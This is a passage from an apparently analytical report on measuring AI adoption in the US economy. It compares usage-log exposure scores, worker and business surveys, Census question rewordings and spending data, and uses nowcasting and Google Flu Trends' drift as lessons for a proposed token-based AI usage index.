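| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% (0.08) | 0.1% (0.01) |
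| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% (0.02) | 0.2% (0.02) |

Economists use usage logs to build occupational exposure scores, then treat each score as a fixed property of the occupation. If it were fixed, it shouldn't matter whose logs they used. Yin and Ogut tested this by running the same regression of employment on exposure ten times, changing only the exposure score. All ten scores came from Anthropic's or Microsoft's logs.

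Two of the ten scores already included a correction. Among the other eight, the estimated fall in employment for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, a 1.9-fold difference. Both extremes came from Anthropic's consumer logs, one from December 2024 and the other from February 2026. The differences between the scores were statistically significant for wages and labour force participation, but not quite for employment.

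Yin and Ogut found that consumer and enterprise logs from the same company gave estimates with opposite signs, but only when the scores combined the logs with ratings of what AI can do. Even then, the positive enterprise estimates (between 0.02 and 0.06 points) were all statistically indistinguishable from zero. With scores built from conversation shares alone, both channels gave negative estimates. There is probably a real difference between the channels, because in the two later releases the gap is about twice its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to who the users are, because the same classifier processed both sets of logs. Another possibility is that a program sending thousands of requests produces different text from a person typing, and the classifier handles it differently.

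The correction divides a score by ψ. It shrank the estimate from Microsoft's logs by 42 percent, and the one from a score that combines Anthropic's logs with capability ratings by 93 percent. A published estimate of how exposure relates to official forecasts of job growth shrank by 45 percent. Before the correction, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. Afterwards they were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. In a simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund, using the corrected ranking instead of the original sent 39 percent of the money to different occupations.

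### Does the truth lie between the two estimates?

Dividing by ψ corrects for which occupations appear in the logs, but not for which parts of their work people take to a chatbot. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the raw and corrected estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true value. In the job forecasts, an extra standard deviation of exposure is associated with ten-year growth 0.38 to 0.70 points lower.

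The range is valid only if the remaining bias pushes the estimate in the same direction as the bias they removed and isn't large enough to reverse the order of the two estimates. They state in their appendix that nobody can verify these conditions with the data platforms now release. There are also two reasons to doubt that the conditions hold.

Yin and Ogut's own algebra implies that correcting for overrepresented occupations should move the estimate further from zero, but all the corrections moved it closer. If logs overrepresent the most exposed occupations, the score exaggerates the differences between occupations by some factor λ above 1, and the regression returns β/λ, which is closer to zero than the true effect β. Yin and Ogut do put their scores on a common scale before running the regressions, which removes a simple stretching factor but doesn't explain the shrinkage either. On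 that scale, an imperfect score can only bring the estimate closer to zero, as long as the score relates to employment solely through exposure. The larger estimate would then be the better one, and the true effect would be even further from zero.

So something else must be causing the shrinkage. One possibility is noise, because dividing by a ψ of 0.02 multiplies any random error in an occupation's score by 50, and noisy scores shrink estimates. Another is that the raw scores picked up trends unrelated to AI. In six of the ten versions, employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations was already diverging before 2022.

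The other reason for doubt comes from a survey. When Yin and Ogut replaced the log-based score with workers' own reports of using AI, an extra standard deviation was associated with growth 1.67 points higher, with a standard error of 0.46. That is well outside the range and has the opposite sign. This doesn't refute the estimate, because reported use differs from exposure and the survey covered only 270 occupations, compared with more than 750. But it makes the range look more like a test of how much one correction matters than like bounds on the true value.

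### Why chats end up under the wrong task

The reports of AI use came from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues run. It asks about 5,000 American adults in each round. Workers give their occupation, see the ten most important tasks that O*NET lists for it, and tick the ones they do and the ones they use AI for. Four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 gave Bick and colleagues enough answers to calculate how AI use divides among the 332 activities, and to compare the result with each company's logs. These are the correlations:

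| | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | | |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.38 | |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Every correlation between the sources is below 0.4, and the logs differ from one another about as much as they differ from the survey. The order of the activities is more similar across sources, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.69, because a few very large categories cause most of the differences. A single activity accounts for between half and two-thirds of the squared difference between the survey and each company's logs.

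In OpenAI's data, 15.1 percent of messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Many other people edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help with data analysis. The right entry is "Research topics in area of expertise", but a classifier that has only the text may well choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

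Chats from people in all sorts of jobs therefore end up under generic entries. The ten largest activities make up 46 to 61 percent of the chats in the companies' logs, but 22 percent of AI use in the survey. When an analyst converts tasks into occupations, the professor's chat counts as use by data analysts. Merging the 332 activities into nine broad groups should remove most of this misfiling, and it raises the survey's correlation with OpenAI's logs to 0.58 and with Anthropic's to 0.56. The correlation with Microsoft's logs rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, so some of the disagreement must have other causes, such as differences between the users.

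Even a perfect classifier would not make the two measures equal, because

share of chats about a task ∝ share of all work that is this task × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per use

A task that takes ten attempts at a prompt looks ten times as important in the logs as a task that takes one. The survey measures the first two terms but not the third.

The survey has problems too. Its largest activity, "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", accounts for 4.1 percent of AI use but almost none of the chats in any company's logs. A manager who has a chatbot polish an email could reasonably tick that box, so the survey probably overstates broad purposes just as the logs overstate generic actions. It also covers only ten tasks per worker, and its respondents come from a commercial online panel, not a random sample. Bick and colleagues weight them to match official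 statistics, and the survey also matches official data on earnings and time in a job, which they didn't weight for. That is reassuring, but the Household Pulse shows that weighting can fail on a new question, and REACT was a much stronger benchmark than this survey.

Misfiling also undermines ψ, which is supposed to show who uses a platform. Anthropic surveyed its users in spring 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Managers were 23 percent of respondents, compared with 7 percent of US employment. But only 4 percent of sessions matched management tasks, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other things, such as writing. Going by sessions, management is underrepresented by almost half. Going by people, it is overrepresented threefold. Yin and Ogut's correction uses sessions, so it would scale management up when it should perhaps scale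 it down. (Managers may also be keener on answering surveys, and Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, so the threefold figure is itself uncertain.)

### What logs do better than surveys

Logs are most useful for comparing one platform's users with themselves at another time or on another task, because a bias that is the same on both sides cancels. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time, and found that tax questions in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, stayed high on the 15th, the filing deadline, and dropped sharply on the 16th. Anthropic's user base can't have changed much in two days. A quarterly survey would have missed the spike, and few people could remember accurately which day they asked.

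Logs also record things that workers would struggle to report. Workers can say in a survey whether they used AI to write, but not easily how much of the work they handed over. In Claude's chat and desktop products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a single human instruction. Logs also capture tasks that survey designers didn't think to include, which matters when uses are changing quickly.

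Anthropic's linked survey combines some of these advantages. Respondents report their occupation, which the classifier lacks, and their sessions record details they would forget. But the survey covers only Claude's users. If a provider linked its logs to a random sample of the whole workforce, with each worker's consent, the same design would also show how its users differ from other workers, which an AI equivalent of δ requires.

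## Why surveys of AI adoption give different answers

Even with a perfect random sample, researchers have to decide whom to ask and how to phrase the question. Three American surveys made different choices in late 2025 and produced figures of 18, 41 and 78 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a staff note from the Federal Reserve Board, compares them:

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
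|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses a round | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 adults | Generative AI "for your job" | 41% of workers |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI |

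The three figures could all be right. A company with 1,000 employees, 400 of whom use a chatbot at work, adds one firm to the Census figure, 400 workers to the second and 1,000 to the third.

People often repeat a survey's figure without saying whether it counts firms or workers. Goldschlag describes the Atlanta Fed result as 78 percent of US firms, but it is a share of the workforce. The range of 9 to 78 percent for business AI use therefore compares a share of firms with a share of the workforce. Counting each firm in the Atlanta Fed's sample equally gives 69.4 percent, but that isn't the share of US firms either, because more than a quarter of the sampled firms have at least 250 employees, compared with 0.9 percent of all US firms.

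### How far reweighting goes

Weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate because large firms are more likely to use AI. The table combines Allen's shares of firms and employment with Census adoption rates for spring 2026, which LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI* lists by firm size. The rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees is the unweighted average of the rates for four narrower size groups.

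| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 19.8% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25.8% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32.0% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37.3% |

firm-weighted rate = (0.95 × 19.8) + (0.026 × 25.8) + (0.015 × 32.0) + (0.009 × 37.3) = 20.3 percent

employment-weighted rate = (0.266 × 19.8) + (0.076 × 25.8) + (0.097 × 32.0) + (0.562 × 37.3) = 31.3 percent

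The first result is slightly above the official 19.8 percent in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) because the simple average gives the smallest firms too little weight. The second is close to what Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) calculated from the survey's own data for November 2025 to January 2026. Their paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

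Weighting therefore closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18 and 78 percent. No weighting of these four size groups could close the whole gap, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component, here 37.3 percent. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the heaviest users in the Census data, the employment-weighted rate is only 60 to 70 percent.

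The rest of the gap must come from what the surveys asked, who answered, and which firms took part. Both surveys asked about AI in more than one way, which helps to separate these causes:

| What the figure counts | Share | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in a business function (Census) | 18% | |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | 14 |
| Firms whose workers use AI for tasks, weighted by employment (Census) | 41% | 9 |
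| Firms generating text with large language models, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed) | 54% | 13 |
| Firms using any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed) | 78% | 24 |

Changing the question within the same survey accounts for 33 of the 60 points. The Atlanta Fed's list includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse with robots but no chatbots counts as an AI user. The split is rough because some firms answer yes to one Census question and no to the other. Taking the steps in a different order would also change their sizes.

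The 13-point gap between the two surveys could come from differences in wording, sampling or respondents. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Firm Data on AI* that senior executives are the best people to ask about their own firms. The Atlanta Fed recruits its panel members by telephone, verifies their identities and does not pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. Census forms may go to junior employees who know less about the firm, although Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about whether this matters.

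In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. If all of those businesses did, the firm-weighted rate would rise from 18 to at most 29 percent. Some respondents may also have answered no by mistake, and nobody knows how many. Other firms may overreport AI use, since Allen suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report it because it makes their firm look efficient.

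### Workers and employers can't both be right

If 41 percent of workers use AI at work, at least 41 percent must work at firms where someone uses it. The Census figure for firms whose workers use AI, weighted by employment, is also 41 percent, so both figures can be exactly right only if everyone at those firms uses AI and nobody elsewhere does. Weekly use, at 35 percent of workers, better matches the short period that Census questions usually cover, but it would still require six out of seven employees at those firms to use AI every week.

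The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, since the Census leaves out farms and businesses without employees, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either many employers don't know what their staff are doing, or the worker survey is too high. Other worker surveys support the second explanation. Goldschlag reports that Pew Research found 21 percent of workers using AI at work in 2025, and Gallup found 19 percent. A fourth worker survey, by Hartley and colleagues, found 36 percent in December 2025. Differences in wording probably matter too, so 41 percent is best treated as the upper end of a range from around 20 percent.

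### A change of case definition

A case definition is the rule epidemiologists use to decide what counts as a case of a disease, and changing it can make an epidemic appear or disappear in the statistics. In 1993 the CDC widened the US definition of AIDS. Until then, a person with HIV counted only after developing one of a list of illnesses. The new definition added three illnesses to the list and also counted anyone with HIV whose CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, had fallen below 200 per microlitre of blood. Reported cases rose from about 49,000 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993.

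About 55,000 of the 1993 cases qualified through the new criteria. Without them the total was about 48,000, so the apparent doubling came mostly from the change in definition. The CDC could work this out because case reports recorded which criteria each patient met. But dropping the new cases would have made the counts for later years too low, because patients already reported for a low cell count would not be counted again when they fell ill. CDC statisticians therefore estimated when those patients would develop one of the illnesses in the old definition, and followed the trend in illnesses instead.

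In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from about 10 to 17 percent. The old wording was meant to leave out simple jobs such as drafting emails, but 85 percent of businesses that use generative AI use it for emails, documents or other communications. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the bureau's interviewers also met people who thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services.

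Joining the two series requires an assumption about how the old answers relate to the new ones. The simplest options are

ratio splice: old figure × (17.3 ÷ 10)

level splice: old figure + (17.3 − 10)

where 17.3 percent is the first result under the new wording. Goldschlag gives the rate at the beginning of 2024 as 4.6 percent under the old wording. The ratio splice turns this into 8.0 percent and the level splice into 11.9 percent. Adoption then grew by 117 percent up to November 2025 according to the first, and by 45 percent according to the second. Real growth during the weeks between the two wordings adds a little more uncertainty, but probably less than one point, since the old series had been rising by about a third of a point a month.

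A single national ratio also fits individual industries badly. Switching the wording raised the rate by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. In manufacturing, this implies a rise from 4.7 to 12.2 percent, while applying the national ratio would have given 8.2. The ratio also differs between questions about current and planned use. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* shows current use going from about 10 to 18 percent, but planned use from 14 to 21.

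Asking the old and new questions during the same period would have settled much of this. The bureau divides its sample of 1.2 million businesses into six panels, so it could have kept asking one panel the old question for a few months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it did ask businesses about their use of AI in 15 separate functions, including production. Researchers could use those answers as a partial substitute, counting AI users under something close to the old definition. The result would not match the old series exactly, because it wouldn't reproduce businesses' misunderstandings of the old question.

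The old definition had already misled people. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used answers to the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses, and interpreted this as a sign of weak demand. But the figure counts everyone employed at a firm that uses AI in production, so it is a poor measure of how many people use AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate was around 12 percent in September 2025 under the old wording and around 30 percent by February 2026 under the new one, so large firms were evidently using AI mostly outside production.

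### When the government renamed AI

The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order on terminology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The examples in the question also changed, so any effect of the new name is hard to separate from the effect of the new examples.

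Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports adoption of 24.6 percent in the last round before the survey's wording changed, 24.2 percent in the first round after, and 25.0 percent in the next. Consecutive rounds go to different panels, and each business answers every 12 weeks, so it is better to compare the same panel's answers before and after the change. Adoption in the first panel to see the new wording rose 2.4 points over those 12 weeks, from 21.8 to 24.2 percent, and in the second it rose 2.6 points, from 22.4 to 25.0 percent. The equivalent rises in the six rounds before the change were between 1.8 and 3.2 points, so the new wording has had no visible effect on the share answering yes.

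The renaming may have affected the other answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of unsure businesses rose to 13.9 percent after the change, although nobody has established that the renaming caused the increase. Businesses that would previously have answered "no" could be choosing "do not know" instead, which would leave the adoption rate unchanged.

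### Is Europe ahead of America?

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms have found the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that the wording of the firm surveys explains most of this discrepancy. The European survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Only about 21 percent of EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35 percent for marketing and sales.

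In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4 percent. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied the European relationship between use in production and use for any purpose to the American figure. They predicted that 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose, a rate similar to those of the leading European countries. When the Census Bureau changed its question a few months later, it found that 17 percent did. The same method would have predicted 45 percent for October 2025, when 10 percent of firms used AI in production.

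Wording clearly matters, but the European ratio did not carry over to the United States. The new American question does not resolve the puzzle either, because the EU figure of about 20 percent (five times 4 percent) is still above the American 17 percent. The economists suspect that a list of specific technologies prompts people to remember uses that a general question misses, and they say that leaving out the smallest firms makes little difference. The Atlanta Fed's high figures, which also come from a list, fit that explanation. Asking a sample of American firms the European question would test it directly.

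### What spending data add

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, counts a business as an AI user if it pays for AI products. By that measure, 46.6 percent of its customers used AI in December 2025. Its lead economist had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was too low. The bureau's interviews support his criticism of the old question, but the corrected question gave 18 percent, well below Ramp's estimate.

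Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American businesses, and Goldschlag warns that without reweighting they can't show national trends. Firms that buy expense software may well be quicker to buy AI software. Spending data also miss free tools and AI bundled with other products, and Ramp says it probably undercounts businesses that get Gemini through Google's office software. These errors work in opposite directions, so the size of the total bias is unknown. Ramp also has a commercial interest in an index that attracts attention to its data. Its figures are more useful for showing which AI companies its customers pay (36.8 percent pay OpenAI and 16.7 percent pay Anthropic) than for estimating national adoption.

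### Which figure to use

| Question | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US businesses use AI? | Census: 18% at the end of 2025, 25% by November 2026 | Respondents may not know what their colleagues do |
| What share of workers use generative AI at work? | Real-Time Population Survey: 41%, or 12% daily | Pew and Gallup find about half as many users |
| What share of the workforce is at a firm that uses AI? | Between 32% (Census) and 78% (Atlanta Fed) | The answer depends on what counts as AI |
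| How fast is business adoption growing? | Census: from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026 | Comparable only within one wording |
| What share of businesses pay for AI? | None for the whole country; Ramp: 46.6% of its customers | Customers differ from other firms |

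## Late data and indicators that drift

Even a well-worded survey describes a date in the past. The newest AI figures in the 2023 round of the Annual Business Survey were almost two years old when published. Analysts who want a current estimate can scale up an incomplete count, but this goes wrong if the speed of reporting changes. Alternatively, they can use a faster indicator that has moved with the slow figure in the past, but this goes wrong if the two stop moving together, which statisticians call drift.

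### Scaling up an incomplete count

Suppose that the editors of an incident database note the month in which each event happened and the month in which they added it, and that they add everything within three months. At the end of May, with invented numbers, their file looks like this:

| Month of event | Added the same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | On file at the end of May | Estimated total |
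|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| February | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 120 | 120 |
| March | 44 | 33 | 22 | – | 99 | 110 |
| April | 52 | 39 | – | – | 91 | 130 |
| May | 60 | – | – | – | 60 | 150 |

Incidents seem to have halved since February, but only because most of May's reports have not arrived. Epidemiologists call this layout a reporting triangle, because the figures already on file form a triangle. They can fill the empty bottom-right corner with the chain-ladder method, which comes from insurance, as *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* notes. The method estimates how much the file for a month grows with each month that passes:

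after one month: (70 + 84 + 77 + 91) ÷ (40 + 48 + 44 + 52) = 1.75 times as many events

after two months: (90 + 108 + 99) ÷ (70 + 84 + 77) = 1.29 times as many again

after three months: (100 + 120) ÷ (90 + 108) = 1.11 times as many again

Multiplied together, these come to 2.5, so 40 percent of events are on file by the end of the month in which they happen. The estimate for May, called a nowcast because it describes the present, is

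estimated total = events on file ÷ share expected to be on file by now = 60 ÷ 0.40 = 150

Dividing by 0.40 also multiplies the random error by 2.5. By chance alone, May's count could easily have been 52 or 68, which would have given an estimate of 130 or 170.

Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, measure the uncertainty by making nowcasts for earlier dates with only the data available then, and comparing them with the final figures. They tested this on German figures for people in hospital with COVID-19 between November 2021 and April 2022. Their 95 percent intervals contained the final figure 96 percent of the time. Accuracy mattered because, for a while, the German authorities used thresholds in these figures to decide how strict pandemic restrictions should be, according to *Post-processing and weighted combination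 of infectious disease nowcasts*.

### When the delay itself changes

If the database hires more editors and they now add 60 percent of events in the first month, 60 events on file in May mean a total of 100. A formula that still assumes 40 percent gives 150. The editors would notice the error only in June, when they added fewer May events than expected.

*Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* warns that ignoring changes in the reporting delay can severely bias the result. Its model lets the delay change every two weeks. A simpler remedy is to estimate the delay only from recent data, but that leaves less data to work with. When Johnson and colleagues halved the amount of past data, their error score got 8 percent worse, and when they doubled it, the score improved by 6 percent. In some weeks, though, the shorter history did better.

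Delays also differ between groups. In the German data, reports for children under five took 3.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. Applying the national delay to the young children more than doubled the error, mostly by making the estimates too high. Applying one delay to every kind of AI incident would carry the same risk.

When several data streams arrive late, a model that combines them needs a separate delay for each. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance* (Struchen, Vial and Andersson, 2017) simulated disease outbreaks using Swiss farmers' reports of two kinds of cattle death. A model that accounted for the delays detected outbreaks about as well as it would have without them. Ignoring the delays made the model treat reports that had not yet arrived as evidence against an outbreak. However, the simulated delays did not change over time, which made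 the task easier.

### How late the AI streams are

| Stream | New figures | Age on arrival | What changes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | Under a month | The question, reworded in November 2025 and October 2026 |
| Official US job count | Monthly | Weeks | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly one |
| Chip estimates | Quarterly | About a quarter | Corrections, one of them about 1 million H100e |
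| Productivity statistics | Quarterly | Months | Years of revisions |
| Annual Business Survey | Yearly | Almost two years | Little, but the next round is a year away |
| Usage logs | When the provider chooses | Unpredictable | Sampling and classification methods |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimates each month's job count from the employers that have replied so far. It revises the count in each of the next two months as more replies come in, and once a year it corrects the level using unemployment insurance tax records. In August 2025 it cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. A revision of that size could make a smaller AI effect on hiring appear or disappear in the data.

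The reporting triangle suits cases like this, where some of the data arrive early and somebody keeps the first releases. It can't help with the Annual Business Survey, which publishes nothing until all the results are ready. To estimate those results sooner, analysts need a faster indicator and have to work out how it relates to the survey.

### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to close a much shorter gap. The CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's search records were a day old.

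Its engineers took weekly counts of the 50 million most common American search queries and tested how well each one, on its own, would have matched the CDC's figures for nine regions between 2003 and 2007. They kept the best 45 and added them up to get Q, the share of all searches that were about flu. Then they fitted

log(I ÷ (1 − I)) = α × log(Q ÷ (1 − Q)) + e

where I is the share of visits for flu-like illness and e is the error. On 42 later weeks that they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

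One early warning was that searches for high school basketball came close to making the list, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by coincidence.

### The misses of 2009 and 2011 to 2013

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread outside the usual season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up how far visits for flu-like illness rose above their normal level in each week of that wave. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Flu Trends.

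*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports a correlation of only 0.29 between the model's estimates and flu-like doctor visits in the spring 2009 wave. Searches about complications had made up 42 percent of the model's search volume, but in 2009 people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the number of flu-like visits implied. Google refitted the model that September, and the correlation for the spring rose to 0.95. But the new model had been fitted to those same weeks, so the improvement didn't show how well it would do in future.

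The refitted model then failed in the opposite direction, with estimates above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season it estimated that 10.6 percent of visits were for flu-like illness, when the true figure was 6.1 percent, and it put the peak three weeks late. Summed over the season, its excess above normal was 2.7 times the CDC's.

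Correlation would not have revealed this. In 2012–13 the estimates still explained 90 percent of the weekly variation in the CDC's figures, because both series rose and fell at roughly the same time. Olson and colleagues also found that the models fit worse once they were in live use. The share of variation explained by the original model fell from 91 to 64 percent nationally, and from 89 to 3 percent in New York.

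### Why it drifted

Google's engineers blamed news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they thought had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues doubt this in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. The estimate was already about 65 percent too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the headlines. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic had also received heavy coverage.

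The group had published its own explanation in March 2014, attributing the model's errors to Google's repeated changes to its search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so the same number of sick people could now produce more flu searches. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody outside Google could test the explanation properly because the company never published the 45 queries.

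The other fault, which is easier to establish, is that Flu Trends did not use recent CDC reports, even though its error in one week was a good guide to its error in the next. Over the period of overestimates, its average error was 0.49 percentage points. A forecast from old CDC data and the time of year had an average error of 0.31, and adding Flu Trends to that forecast reduced the error to 0.23. The search data was therefore useful alongside the official series, but Google was using it as a replacement.

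In 2013 Google changed the Flu Trends model to reduce the effect of search spikes caused by news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and by about 30 percent at the peak. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Models that repaired it

Yang, Santillana and Kou refitted their model, ARGO, every week using only the previous two years of data (*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, 2015). ARGO combines past CDC figures with individual search terms, and a penalty in the fitting drops most of the terms, keeping an average of 14 out of 100 each week. A term that stops tracking flu loses its weight. Flu Trends could not reduce the weight of a single term because it added all the terms together first.

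The table shows the typical size of each model's errors as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's CDC figure. A number above 1 means the model was less accurate than repeating last week's figure.

| Period | Flu Trends | CDC data from the last three weeks only | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
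| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

These are retrospective tests by ARGO's inventors, but other teams got similar results with comparable methods. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Flu Trends to a constantly refitted model cut its error by between 16 and 53 percent, depending on how much past data the model used. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected the original estimates using the latest official figures, which reduced the squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's first releases, which the agency revises for weeks as late reports come in. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019)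 extended ARGO to regions, with an error 30 percent below that of the best alternative tested.

Refitting can correct a model only as fast as official data arrive. ARGO underestimated the first week of the 2009 pandemic, and refitting corrected the error a week later because the CDC publishes new data every week.

An automatic refit assumes that the official series is stable. *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* (Eales, McCaw and Shearer, 2024) shows that counts of positive tests change when testing habits change or when another illness with similar symptoms is circulating. The nearest equivalent in AI data is a change in survey wording. An automatic refit would have treated the jump after the Census Bureau's November 2025 rewording as a sudden increase in AI use.

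### A flu tracker for AI

Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose something similar for AI in Brookings' *Counting AI*. Their Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea they credit to the policy group SeedAI, would combine surveys with token counts from the major AI providers to show AI use by industry and region. Since a token of text and a generated image are not comparable, the providers' figures would first be converted into "normalized token equivalents". Makridis and Brynjolfsson compare the index to GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's estimate of economic growth, which changes as new data come in.

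Anyone can check GDPNow's estimates against the figure the government later publishes, but the AI index has no such figure yet. Makridis and Brynjolfsson point out that the Business Trends and Outlook Survey doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI. Gallup's panel of workers is closer to what they need, and Gallup has asked about AI every quarter since 2025 (Makridis also works for Gallup). In the last quarter of 2025, nearly 26 percent of respondents used AI daily or frequently during the week, and another 19 percent used it at least sometimes during the year. An index fitted to frequent use could move quite differently from one fitted to any use.

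Tokens could drift away from either measure for several reasons:

- **Agents.** A chat request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out uses 9,000 tokens. A coding agent's request with a 128,000-token prompt uses 129,000, or 14 times as many. If the same workers switched from chatbots to agents, the count would soar without a single new user.
- **Caching.** If nine-tenths of the agent's prompt were text reused from earlier requests and the index left that part out, the request would count as 13,800 tokens instead of 129,000. A provider that changed its caching, or how it reported it, would move the index.
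- **Prices and budgets.** Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a free-for-all among tech workers, which some called "tokenmaxxing", before many businesses discovered how expensive it was. Cutting waste would lower the count even if the useful work stayed the same. Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*, a company blog post, concerns an index that blends spending into a price per million tokens. If that price fell by 20 percent and budgets stayed the same, businesses would buy 25 percent more tokens.
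- **New products.** A new kind of product needs a new conversion rate, and somebody has to choose it before there is any survey evidence on how people use the product.

Weighting the tokens may help. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), of the technology group G42, propose a score that discounts old and repetitive tokens and accounts for how often people use AI, how complex their tasks are and how much the system does by itself. But each weight can also go out of date.

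### Rules that would expose the drift

The index first needs a stated target, such as the share of workers who use AI at least weekly, as measured by one survey question with a set wording. Its publishers could then refit the relationship between token use and that target after every survey, and start again whenever the wording changed.

The experience with flu suggests fitting chats, agents, reused text and images separately, because combining them into a single total in token equivalents would repeat Google's mistake of adding up the 45 queries. But there are few surveys to fit them to. Gallup asked about AI once a year from 2023 and quarterly from 2025, which gives about ten readings by the end of 2026, enough to estimate one or two coefficients but not a dozen. Splitting the readings by industry would provide more numbers, but they would not be fully independent, because a new agent would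 affect many industries at once.

The publishers should also release each estimate before the survey result it is meant to predict, leave it unchanged, and then publish how far off it was. Google's record-keeping shows why. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates contained the 2008 model's. They could confirm this only from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive.

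The obvious benchmark for the index's error is the error from reusing the previous survey's figure. Google Flu Trends did worse than that kind of benchmark for three seasons in a row. If the index did too, the token counts would be adding error.

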